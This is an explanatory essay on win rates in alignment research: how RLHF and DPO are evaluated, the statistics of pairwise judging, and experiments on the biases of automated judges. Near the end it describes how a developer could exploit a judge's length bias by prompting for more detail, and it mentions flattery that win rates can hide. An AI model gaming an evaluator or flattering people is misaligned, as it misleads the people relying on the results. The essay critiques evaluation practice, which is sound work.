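# Win rates in alignment research and the changes in behaviour they hide

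## How alignment gains are measured and reported

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it now deals with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text in reply to a prompt. The usual evidence that a new alignment method works is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's answer to another model's. A tie usually counts as half a win. A paper may report that its method raises the win rate from 55% to 60%, and most readers will take those five points as the size of the improvement.

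### Preference tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model trained only this way is not a good assistant, since it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on sample answers written by people and then by preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better and the other worse.

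The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They hired people to read a post and two summaries and pick the better one. They used these choices to train a reward model, a copy of the language model with an extra output that gives each summary a score. Training raises the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's, until the gap predicts the odds that a person would choose the first. The language model then writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. When the team let the language model drift far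 enough, people liked its summaries less, though the reward model still predicted a strong preference for them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. They showed that a tuned model already contains an implicit reward, based on the logarithm of how much likelier it is than the starting model to write a given answer. Their method, DPO, therefore trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A setting called β controls how closely the model is kept to its starting point. DPO is simpler than RLHF and needs less computation, and researchers have since published many variants.

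Under either method, the label in each pair records which answer someone chose but not why. A person may pick an answer because it is correct, thorough or kind, and the training data look the same in each case.

### From one prompt to a published number

An evaluation repeats the same kind of comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this prompt as typical of what OpenAI's customers sent: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." The new model writes one list and a baseline model writes another. The baseline stays the same throughout the evaluation, so that every new model is compared with the same one. A judge then reads the prompt and both lists, without knowing which model wrote which, and decides which list is better. The judge may be a person or an automated judge, which is a language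 model instructed to compare two answers.

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half, and the win rate is the average over all prompts. If the new model wins on 463 of 805 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 302, its win rate is (463 + 20) / 805, or exactly 60%. This figure leaves out whatever the judge noticed about any single pair of answers.

A model's win rate depends on what it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, an early relative of ChatGPT, to the older GPT-3 on 85% of prompts. When the team gave GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples to imitate, labellers preferred the same InstructGPT model on 71%.

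### Where the numbers come from

Researchers first used human comparisons, and they still check other methods against them. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and the labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most academic papers now use automated judges on fixed sets of prompts, and two such benchmarks dominate.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into an early chatbot demonstration. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the baseline model as GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and the judge as a version of the same model. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the new model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%. The benchmark also offers a length-controlled win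 rate, which estimates what the score would be if both models' answers were equally long.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. To select them, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 prompts written by members of the public into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The topics that scored well included game development and mathematical proof but not "Flirty Texting Strategies", so an Arena-Hard win rate mostly reflects the judge's preferences on technical requests. The judge works out its own answer first, then rates its preference between the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model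 and costs about $20.

Public arenas have no fixed prompts and no fixed baseline. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now simply Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain the procedure: a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Since each model meets a different mix of opponents, raw win rates would not be comparable, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This is a statistical model, dating from 1952, that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

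P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 3 to 2, and the formula puts A's strength about 0.41 above B's. If B also beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, B is 0.41 above C and A is 0.81 above C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if no visitor has seen the two side by side.

Arena's *FAQ* describes today's rankings as based on the same statistical model, extended to adjust for style. The published scores look like chess ratings, and small gaps at the top correspond to nearly even votes. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, voters would choose the first model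 over the seventh about 53% of the time.

All of these scores are relative, so they can stay the same while people's satisfaction changes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% as voters became harder to please. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend across 2024.

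### How the win rate became the main result

The early papers reported other measures alongside the win rate. The main result from Stiennon and colleagues was that people preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size without preference tuning. Their models had learned to write longer summaries, so they corrected for length, which reduced the preference over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. They also had labellers rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. The tuned models improved on all three, most clearly on coverage, meaning how much of the original post's important content a summary included.

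Besides the 85% win rate, InstructGPT's evaluation reported how specific behaviours changed. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers check each answer for invented facts, ignored instructions and harmful advice. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the tuned models made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. They initially got worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, so the team changed the training procedure to reduce the losses.

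Rafailov and colleagues measured DPO's success at summarisation and dialogue by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement-learning method. They also checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human raters by comparing the two methods' summaries directly. Which method won depended on the wording of GPT-4's instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time, on the same summaries, when the instructions also mentioned conciseness. Human raters chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

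By 2024, a paper could claim success on win rates alone. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports its results in the abstract as a 90% win rate against human-written summaries and a 56% win rate on Arena-Hard prompts. Win rates take less time and money to measure, which probably explains much of the change. A checklist like InstructGPT's needs trained labellers, whereas anyone can run AlpacaEval in an afternoon and compare the result with dozens of earlier ones.

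### What recent papers report and leave out

The habit persists in 2026, and one paper shows its limits with unusual clarity. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, object that ordinary DPO applies the same β to every training pair. They argue that informative pairs about safety or factual accuracy should shape the model more strongly than pairs that differ only in style. So they had three commercial language models inspect 59,960 training pairs and record the main difference between the two answers: safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style. The annotators also estimated how large the difference was and how sure they were of it, and these two estimates set β for each pair. The training data therefore came with a description of the behaviour at stake in every comparison. The main results table has no such description. It gives AlpacaEval win rates for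 four small models, here with the best setting of each method:

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SP2DPO, length-controlled | SP2DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 18.89% | 7.55% | 18.01% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 54.22% | 42.15% | 55.59% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | 26.77% | 31.23% | 27.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 33.66% | 34.19% | 33.73% |

On the length-controlled measure, Gemma gained about one point and Mistral lost slightly more. These figures do not show whether any of the four models became safer or more accurate, although improving safety and accuracy was much of the reason for the method. He et al. acknowledge that AlpacaEval does not directly test domain-specific factual accuracy and is not a comprehensive safety benchmark.

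Other papers from the same year follow the pattern with smaller margins. The main table of *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) lists the raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and average answer length. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the new method leads on AlpacaEval with 25.15%, against 24.60% for DPO. That gap equals about four prompts out of 805. The comparison is also indirect, because AlpacaEval compared each method's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, not with the other method's.

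Some papers report more than bare win rates. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives confidence intervals for its Arena-Hard results and reports that the scores for its own method (41.5%) and DPO (42.9%) do not differ significantly. The intervals help readers avoid mistaking noise for progress, but they do not show how the two models' behaviour differs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports results on six tests with known answers, including school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These tests can reveal a loss of knowledge or accuracy, but none measures how readily the model refuses requests or how much it flatters users.

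A win rate of 60% means that one judge preferred the new model's answers to those of one baseline in 60% of comparisons on a particular set of prompts. This may reflect a real improvement, but the win rate alone does not show whether the answers became more accurate, longer or more flattering, or whether the model became less willing to refuse.

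## What a win rate does and does not determine

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a reason beyond convenience to report win rates. It proves that if a researcher has only preference data, any reasonable single score for a model must be a form of win rate.

In Zhang and Ranganath's proof, an evaluation starts with a prompt x from some collection. The new model writes an answer y, the baseline model writes an answer y₀, and the judge prefers y with probability P(y beats y₀ | x). A scoring rule takes all of this and returns one number. Zhang and Ranganath place two conditions on the rule.

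The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest evaluation, with one prompt x, one possible answer y from the new model and one possible answer y₀ from the baseline. The score must equal h(P(y beats y₀ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a more strongly preferred answer always earns a higher score. A rule that broke this condition could give a high score to a model whose only answer the judge dislikes.

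Prevalence-consistency, the second condition, requires each prompt and answer to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If 30% of the prompts ask for advice, those prompts supply 30% of the weight in the score. If the model gives a certain answer one time in ten, that answer gets a tenth of the weight for its prompt. The baseline's answers are weighted the same way. The score of a mixture is then the average of its parts' scores, weighted by each part's share of the mixture.

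The two conditions leave only one formula:

score = E_x E_y E_y₀ [ h( P(y beats y₀ | x) ) ]

The Es denote averages over prompts, over the new model's answers and over the baseline's answers. The proof treats any evaluation as a mixture of simple cases, each with one prompt and one answer from each model. Preference-consistency fixes the score of each simple case and prevalence-consistency fixes how to add the scores up, which leaves only the choice of h open. When h(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary win rate.

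Several common measures fail these conditions. One is how often a model correctly ranks stored pairs of answers, which fails because the model might rarely write such answers itself. DPO's training loss also fails. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with three possible answers in which one model has a lower loss than another (0.59 versus 0.64) but also a slightly lower win rate over the starting model (69% versus 70%). They therefore advise researchers who use DPO to choose between versions of a model by win rate rather than loss.

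In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) defends win rates on practical grounds over having a judge mark each answer separately. Sood re-analysed 480 chatbot answers that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had marked on a scale from 0 to 1, using marks from the stronger GPT-5 as the standard. The small judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its marks had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. A gap between 0.81 and 0.86 therefore means very little. Sood argues that the sign of a difference, meaning which answer is better, deserves more trust than its size. A win rate also keeps its meaning if the judge's scale drifts, and it directly helps developers decide, as they often must, whether a new model beats the old one often enough to justify switching.

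Sood's evidence is weaker than the argument. When the small judge gave two answers different marks, it picked the same winner as GPT-5 in 73.6% of pairs, but most of these pairs compared answers to different prompts, which a win rate never does. Only 49 comparisons used the same prompt for both answers. The judge gave equal marks in 23 of them and agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. Eighteen of those 26 involved a model labelled "unhelpful", and the judge agreed with GPT-5 in all eighteen. It agreed in four of the remaining eight, as often as chance would predict. The data support trusting the judge's choice of winner when one answer is far worse, but papers on new alignment methods usually compare models that are much closer in quality.

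### What the theorem takes for granted

A reader can accept Zhang and Ranganath's proof and still want more than a win rate. One of its premises, which alignment research need not accept, is that an evaluation must end in a single number. Without that premise, the proof gives no reason not to report ten numbers, and a separate win rate for each kind of prompt satisfies both conditions for that kind of prompt.

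The theorem also assumes that preference data are the only guide to what makes an answer good. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge this and claim only that other measures need further assumptions. Alignment researchers routinely make such assumptions, for example that a model should not invent facts even when the reader likes the invention. They can also gather information that preference data don't contain, by looking up whether a claim is true, running a program to see whether it works, or counting how often a model refuses a request.

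The length-controlled win rate already depends on an assumption of this kind. If a judge prefers an answer partly because it is long, the preference data record a win, but the length correction gives the answer less credit for it. The correction breaks preference-consistency because it assumes that length alone should not earn a win, which is sensible but does not come from the data.

Someone who accepts both premises still has to choose h, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers a steady model's answer to the baseline's with probability 60% on every prompt, and prefers an uneven model's answer with probability 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the other half. Their ordinary win rates are 60% and 57%, so the steady model leads. If h is the logarithm of the odds, the steady model scores 0.41 and the uneven one 1.43. Zhang and Ranganath show that standard RLHF, apart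 from its penalty for drifting from the starting model, optimizes the log-odds score, whereas papers usually report the ordinary win rate. Their two conditions give no reason to prefer either measure.

### Two updates with the same win rate

Prevalence-consistency also helps critics of the single number. If the score of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, then the overall win rate W is a weighted average of the win rates in each category of prompt:

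W = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + w_kW_k

Here w₁ is the share of prompts in the first category and W₁ is the win rate in that category. Anyone who has kept item-level results (the outcome for each prompt) can therefore sort the prompts into categories and compute the breakdown without any new comparisons by the judge.

Consider an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts and two possible updates to the same model, with no ties.

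| Category | Prompts | Update A wins | Update B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 400 | 240 (60%) | 172 (43%) |
| Advice | 300 | 180 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| Writing | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 60 (60%) | 8 (8%) |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |

Update A looks like a modest general improvement. With update B, the judge strongly prefers the new model's writing and advice, likes its answers to factual questions somewhat less, and hardly ever prefers its responses to harmful requests. A company that makes a writing assistant might reasonably choose B, while a company whose product answers medical questions should probably avoid it. A paper that reported only the overall result would give a 60% win rate for both updates.

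With a 60% win rate, the new model could have won all 400 factual questions or none of them, because all 600 wins could have come from the other prompts. The same is true of any category that makes up 40% of the prompts or less. Higher win rates rule out more. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, so, leaving ties aside, it lost on at most 15% of all prompts. It must therefore have won at least half the comparisons in any category that made up 30% of the prompts. But it could still have lost every comparison in a category that made up 15%, and harmful requests would probably make up less than that in a benchmark of ordinary chatbot use.

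The overall win rate can also change when neither model does. Suppose a second benchmark has 600 factual questions, 150 requests for advice, 100 writing tasks and 150 harmful requests, and each update performs as before in every category. Update A still scores 60%, but Update B now scores 48%, which would count as a step backwards. Medical researchers face the same problem in trials on syndromes, which can group several diseases together. *A new mathematical analysis of randomized trials applied to critical care syndromes* gives a toy example in which a treatment has an effect of +0.20 in one disease and −0.20 in another. A trial finds a benefit of 0.12 if 80% of its patients have the first disease, and a harm of 0.12 if 80% have the second.

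Someone therefore has to decide how much each category should count. *Who's Winning?* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented trial that assigns treatments to whole groups of patients, such as hospitals. The treatment helps in large groups and harms in small ones. In the same data, it has 2.24 wins for each loss if every patient counts equally, but 0.88 if every group does, which makes it appear harmful. Benchmarks also weight topics differently. Arena-Hard gives each of its topics equal weight, while in the public Arena a topic's weight depends on what visitors choose to type. Either choice is defensible, but a win rate on one benchmark may not carry over to the other.

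A win rate for a single category still measures only preference. Update B's 8% win rate on harmful requests shows that the judge nearly always preferred the old model's answers. The new model may have started helping with these requests, or it may refuse them just as often but more rudely. To find out which, someone has to read the answers and count the refusals.

### Small gains and large losses

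A win counts as 1 whether the new answer is slightly better or far better. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a reliable scale of quality exists. An update improves the answers to 90% of prompts by 1 point each and worsens the answers to the other 10% by 20 points each. It wins 90% of comparisons. The average change in quality is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points.

Such an update might make most answers a little warmer in tone but add dangerous errors to one answer in ten. If people voted between the two versions in a public arena, a Bradley-Terry model would rate the new one about 380 Elo points above the old. By comparison, 24 points separated the first and seventh models on Arena's leaderboard in November 2026.

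AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability instead of a plain win or loss. This probability reflects how consistently the judge would choose an answer, not how much better the answer is. A judge can be 99% sure that a text without a spelling mistake is better than the same text with one, even though the difference is small. Bradley-Terry scores convert that consistency into a distance between scores.

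Some statisticians see an advantage in ignoring the size of each change. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, point out that when researchers measure the share of patients who benefit from a treatment, a large gain in one subgroup cannot outweigh small harms to the majority, as it can in an average. Similarly, a model update that worsens 90% of answers by 1 point and improves 10% by 20 points raises average quality by 1.1 points, but its 10% win rate shows that most answers got worse.

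Which of the two mistakes is worse depends on the use. For a tool that suggests headlines, the majority's experience is a fair guide. For safety, rare and serious failures usually matter most, and Sood accepts that win rates alone are not enough for setting an absolute safety threshold or weighing costs against benefits. Sood's doubts about unstable scores matter less here, because a rater who cannot tell 0.81 from 0.86 can still recognise a dangerous dose of medicine. Checking for serious errors takes only a yes-or-no judgement, and InstructGPT's labellers made checks of this kind.

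An average score would hide different things than a win rate does. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* explains that a treatment can have no effect on average and still help many patients and harm many others. A win rate of 50% can also hide a mixture of many improvements and many harms.

### Comparisons within and across prompts

A win rate has one real advantage over most results from medical trials, which is that it compares two answers to the same prompt. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose an old and a new model receive these quality scores on three prompts:

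| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New model | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The new model wins two of the three comparisons when the two models' answers to the same prompt are compared. If each new score is instead compared with every old score, the new model wins three of nine. Its 3 is higher than only the 2, its 5 is higher than the 2 and the 4, and its 1 is higher than none of the old scores. The new model is better on most prompts, but a randomly chosen answer from it is usually worse than a randomly chosen answer from the old model.

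Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992. The three-in-nine figure is the probability of superiority, the chance that a random result from one group beats a random result from the other. *Probabilistic index* recommends this probability to doctors as a more intuitive measure of a treatment's effect than a measure in standard deviations.

This kind of figure is also easy to misread. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) criticised a widely downloaded article that had interpreted one as the proportion of patients whom a treatment makes worse. The article's example was a weight-loss drug whose users ended up one pound lighter on average than people on a placebo. A random user of the drug had a 48.6% chance of weighing more than a random person on the placebo. If the drug took exactly one pound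 off everybody, it would harm nobody, but the figure would still be 48.6%, because people's weights differ by far more than a pound. Prompts similarly differ in difficulty, so a model that was very slightly better on every prompt would win 100% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but perhaps 51% of comparisons between responses to different prompts.

Patients care about how they would do on one treatment compared with the other, but most trials cannot observe this because each patient receives only one. Gabriel and colleagues stress that even a randomised trial in which every patient follows instructions cannot determine what share of patients benefit without strong, untestable assumptions. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), comparisons within and across patients are guaranteed to agree only under an assumption as strong as an identical effect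 in everyone. Greenland and colleagues mention an exception for conditions where the effect wears off completely, since a patient can then try both treatments in turn.

Even and Josse (2026), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, propose a compromise: compare each treated patient with the most similar untreated one. In their example, a treatment helps four men and harms two women. The women do better than all the men without the treatment and worse than all the men with it. When patients are matched by sex, the treatment wins two-thirds of the comparisons. The usual method, which compares every treated patient with every untreated one, gives it only four wins in nine and would lead to rejecting a treatment that helps most of the patients.

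Perfect matching is easy with language models because a researcher can send the identical prompt to both models, and the first model's answer has no effect on the second's. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Collecting several answers per prompt would show how often each model wins on it. If a paper publishes only the average scores in the table above, 4 for the old model and 3 for the new one, the matching is lost and readers can't tell that the new model did better on two of the three prompts.

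### Baselines and cycles

Researchers often rank new methods by comparing each of them with the same baseline and not with one another. This assumes that a model with a higher win rate against the baseline would also win a direct comparison. Three invented models show how the assumption can fail, even with a judge who always prefers the answer with the higher score:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
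|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge compares three models, Red, Green and Blue, on three prompts. Red beats Green on the first and second, Green beats Blue on the first and third, and Blue beats Red on the second and third. Each model wins 67% of the time against one rival and 33% against the other, so no ranking fits all three results, and the preferences are called non-transitive. The judge's choices are consistent on each prompt, and the cycle appears only when the wins are added up across prompts.

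If Green is the baseline, Red has a win rate of 67% and Blue has 33%. A reader would conclude that Red is much better than Blue, although Blue beats Red on two prompts out of three. Green scores higher than Red when Blue is the baseline, and Blue scores higher than Green when Red is the baseline.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength score, so it cannot represent a cycle. If Red beats Green 67% of the time and Green beats Blue 67% of the time, the model would predict that Red beats Blue 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

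Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge's choices between individual answers, the best possible model is the same for every baseline and every choice of h. Without that assumption, changing the baseline can change which model is best. The result covers only a model that gives a top answer to every prompt. If the gaps between scores correspond to near-certain preferences, Red, Green and Blue fit the formula almost perfectly on each prompt taken separately, but their ranking still depends on the baseline.

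The example is deliberately extreme, and real models may not form cycles often. A large lead over a common baseline is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. But when a new method's win rate against a common baseline is only half a point higher than DPO's, as in one of the 2026 papers, DPO could easily win a direct comparison.

### Raters who disagree

People want different things from a chatbot, and in Zhang and Ranganath's formula, the probability that "the judge" prefers an answer already averages over the raters. A 60% win rate may mean that every rater prefers the new model on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of raters always prefer it and 40% never do. In the second case, a large minority of users would be worse off with every answer. Evaluators can split the overall win rate into a weighted average over groups of raters, as they can with categories of prompt, but only if they recorded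 who gave each rating.

When there are more than two possible answers, the one with the highest average win rate can also differ from the one most raters rank first. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan, and 100 raters rank a flattering answer, a balanced one and a blunt one. From best to worst, sixty raters rank them flattering, balanced, blunt, and the other forty rank them balanced, blunt, flattering. The flattering answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, and the balanced answer beats the blunt one by 100 to 0. Averaged over both comparisons, the win rate is 60% for the flattering answer, 70% for the balanced one and 20% for the blunt one.

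The balanced answer ranks first on this average, although a majority prefers the flattering one. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival it beats on each ballot, produces the same ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning, including the reward models in RLHF, combines the views of differing raters by this rule when the data do not record how the raters differ. Developers who train on pooled ratings therefore settle disagreements between raters by Borda count, though they may never have considered it.

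The Borda count is reasonable here because nobody ranks the balanced answer last, while forty people rank the flattering one last. However, the balanced answer wins under this method only because the blunt answer is among the options. If the raters had compared only the other two, the flattering answer would have won with 60%. If the blunt answer were used as a baseline, the same hundred people's rankings would give the balanced answer a win rate of 100% and the flattering one 60%, which would put the balanced answer ahead.

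## Experiments on what automated judges reward

A win rate from an automated judge measures progress only in the qualities that the judge rewards. Researchers can identify those qualities by changing one feature of an answer and recording how much the score changes. They can also ask the judge to score several criteria separately and see which scores correlate with its verdict, though this is weaker evidence of what causes the verdict.

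### Altering the answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used both methods on Arena-Hard, with their own judging prompt and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They started with the answers of a small version of Meta's Llama 3, tuned with DPO, which the judge had ranked above GPT-4, and made four altered copies of them. They changed one important fact in every answer of one copy themselves, and told GPT-4o-mini to write the other three without changing the facts.

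| Alteration | Loss, as a share of the original score | Effect on a model that started at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% | falls to 37% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | falls to 35% |
| As short as possible | 63% | falls to 15% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% | falls to 2% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges punish an unusual tone severely and are lenient about factual errors, but the alterations they compared differed in size as well as kind. The paper prints every version of one answer, a plan several hundred words long for a chatbot that answers questions from data files. The factual error changes one sentence, which now advises the user to format the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version adds mockery to nearly every line, because the instructions were to annoy the reader as much as possible. A fairer test would compare one rude sentence with one false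 sentence, or make every line false. The experiment shows that judges penalise a thoroughly unpleasant answer far more than an answer with one error, and many human readers might agree with that ranking.

Part of the 63% loss for short answers is a penalty for missing content, because GPT-4o-mini was told to remove "helpful tips" along with stylistic flourishes, and the printed example lost some explanations and suggested tools. Even so, a loss of 63% is hard to reconcile with the judging prompt, which instructed the judge not to favour longer answers and described short ones as typically deserving higher marks for both correctness and conciseness.

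Some additions lower a judge's score. In another test, Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a model's answers, hoping to exploit judges' known bias towards signs of authority. Appending references on the general topic lowered the score by 49%, and spreading five to seven references that closely fitted the question through the text lowered it by 48%. The judge often called the citations unnecessary.

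### Marks for separate criteria

For the second method, Feuer and colleagues had four judges, three OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated the correlation between the average mark each judged model received on a criterion and its overall score. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Averaged over the four judges, the correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

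These figures don't establish that style influenced the verdict most and correctness third most, because the same judge gave every mark in the same reply as its verdict. Human raters who form a good general impression of someone tend to give high marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. If automated judges do the same, a high mark for style may result from the judge's overall preference for the answer rather than cause it.

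The altered answers suggest that the judge did not consistently reward "style" as a single quality, however strongly it correlated with the verdict. The judging prompt defined good style partly as a varied vocabulary. If style in that sense drove the verdict, the copy with repetitive wording should have lost heavily, but it lost only 8%. Tone, which the same criterion covered, had a very large effect.

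The correlations between criteria could also come from the wide range of models tested, from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that writes badly usually gets its facts wrong too, so across such a range almost any sensible measure of quality will correlate with any other. Conciseness was the exception, which shows that judges did not simply copy their verdict onto every criterion.

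The results are less uniform for single pairs of answers. Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying qualities that could account for many marks. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one factor, and the published results imply correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between them. But a second factor, which the researchers named accuracy, was tied more closely to correctness than to the other criteria, so the judge sometimes marked an answer as accurate but incomplete or poorly written. Safety was almost unrelated to the other criteria. This may be because few Arena-Hard prompts raise a safety question, so the judge usually has little reason to mark two answers differently on safety.

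### How well the marks explain the verdict

A follow-up tested whether judges arrive at their verdicts from the criteria at all. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, again had judges mark Arena-Hard answers on the same five criteria, and fitted a regression to the marks:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

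The verdict and the marks are all on a scale from 1 to 5. The regression chooses the weights β that make the squared errors as small as possible. The unexplained variance is the share of the variation in verdicts that remains in the error term. A second version added squares and products of the marks, in case a judge cared about style only when an answer was correct, for example. It explained just two to four percentage points more. The unexplained share under the better version varied greatly between judges:

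| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning before it answers | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning before it answers | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take these figures as evidence that many judges do not follow their instructions, but part of the variance arises because the new prompt told judges to decide, for each task, how much each criterion should count. A judge that gave most weight to correctness on programming questions and to style on poems would be following the prompt, yet a regression with fixed weights would treat the change in weights as error.

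The software recorded no preference when it could not find a mark in the judge's reply. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's marks and 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the set-up. The 26% for GPT-4o-mini is therefore a better guide to how a working judge behaves than the 90% in the paper's abstract.

The follow-up also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges. This is probably consistent with the regression, because the correlations compare how models rank on each criterion over hundreds of prompts, whereas the regression predicts individual verdicts. A judge can be erratic on single answers and still rank the models in much the same order on every criterion. The regression would leave little unexplained if a judge gave each answer nearly the same mark on every criterion, since any weighting of the marks would then lead to nearly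 the same verdict.

To check for a halo effect, the researchers had judges mark correctness, conciseness and style in separate runs. The scores changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the marks agree only because the judge writes them one after another, but a judge could still form a general impression first and mark each criterion accordingly, even when it sees only one. Inserting a factual error and checking whether the style mark drops would test this directly.

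### What Bradley-Terry scoring adds

Arena-Hard turns the raw verdicts into wins and losses, counts "much better" three times as heavily as "better", and fits a Bradley-Terry model. It publishes the resulting scores rather than the verdicts. Feuer and colleagues found that after this conversion the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall scores. They argue that it hides the judges' inconsistency and makes the ranking look almost certain.

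Some of that certainty is justified, because random errors on single prompts cancel out over 1,000 judgments. But the regression also inflates it. The study's lists contain at most twelve models, and if each supplies one data point, a formula with six adjustable numbers will usually fit closely. The version with squares and products has 21 adjustable numbers, enough to fit any twelve scores perfectly, so its reported 100% is uninformative.

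The more serious problem is that averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If a judge slightly favours longer answers on every prompt, adding more prompts will narrow the confidence interval around the score but will not correct the score.

### How length control works

The preference for longer answers is the best studied of this kind. Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a developer could exploit it without changing the model. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline model, to answer with as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the figure was 22.9%. Asking Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

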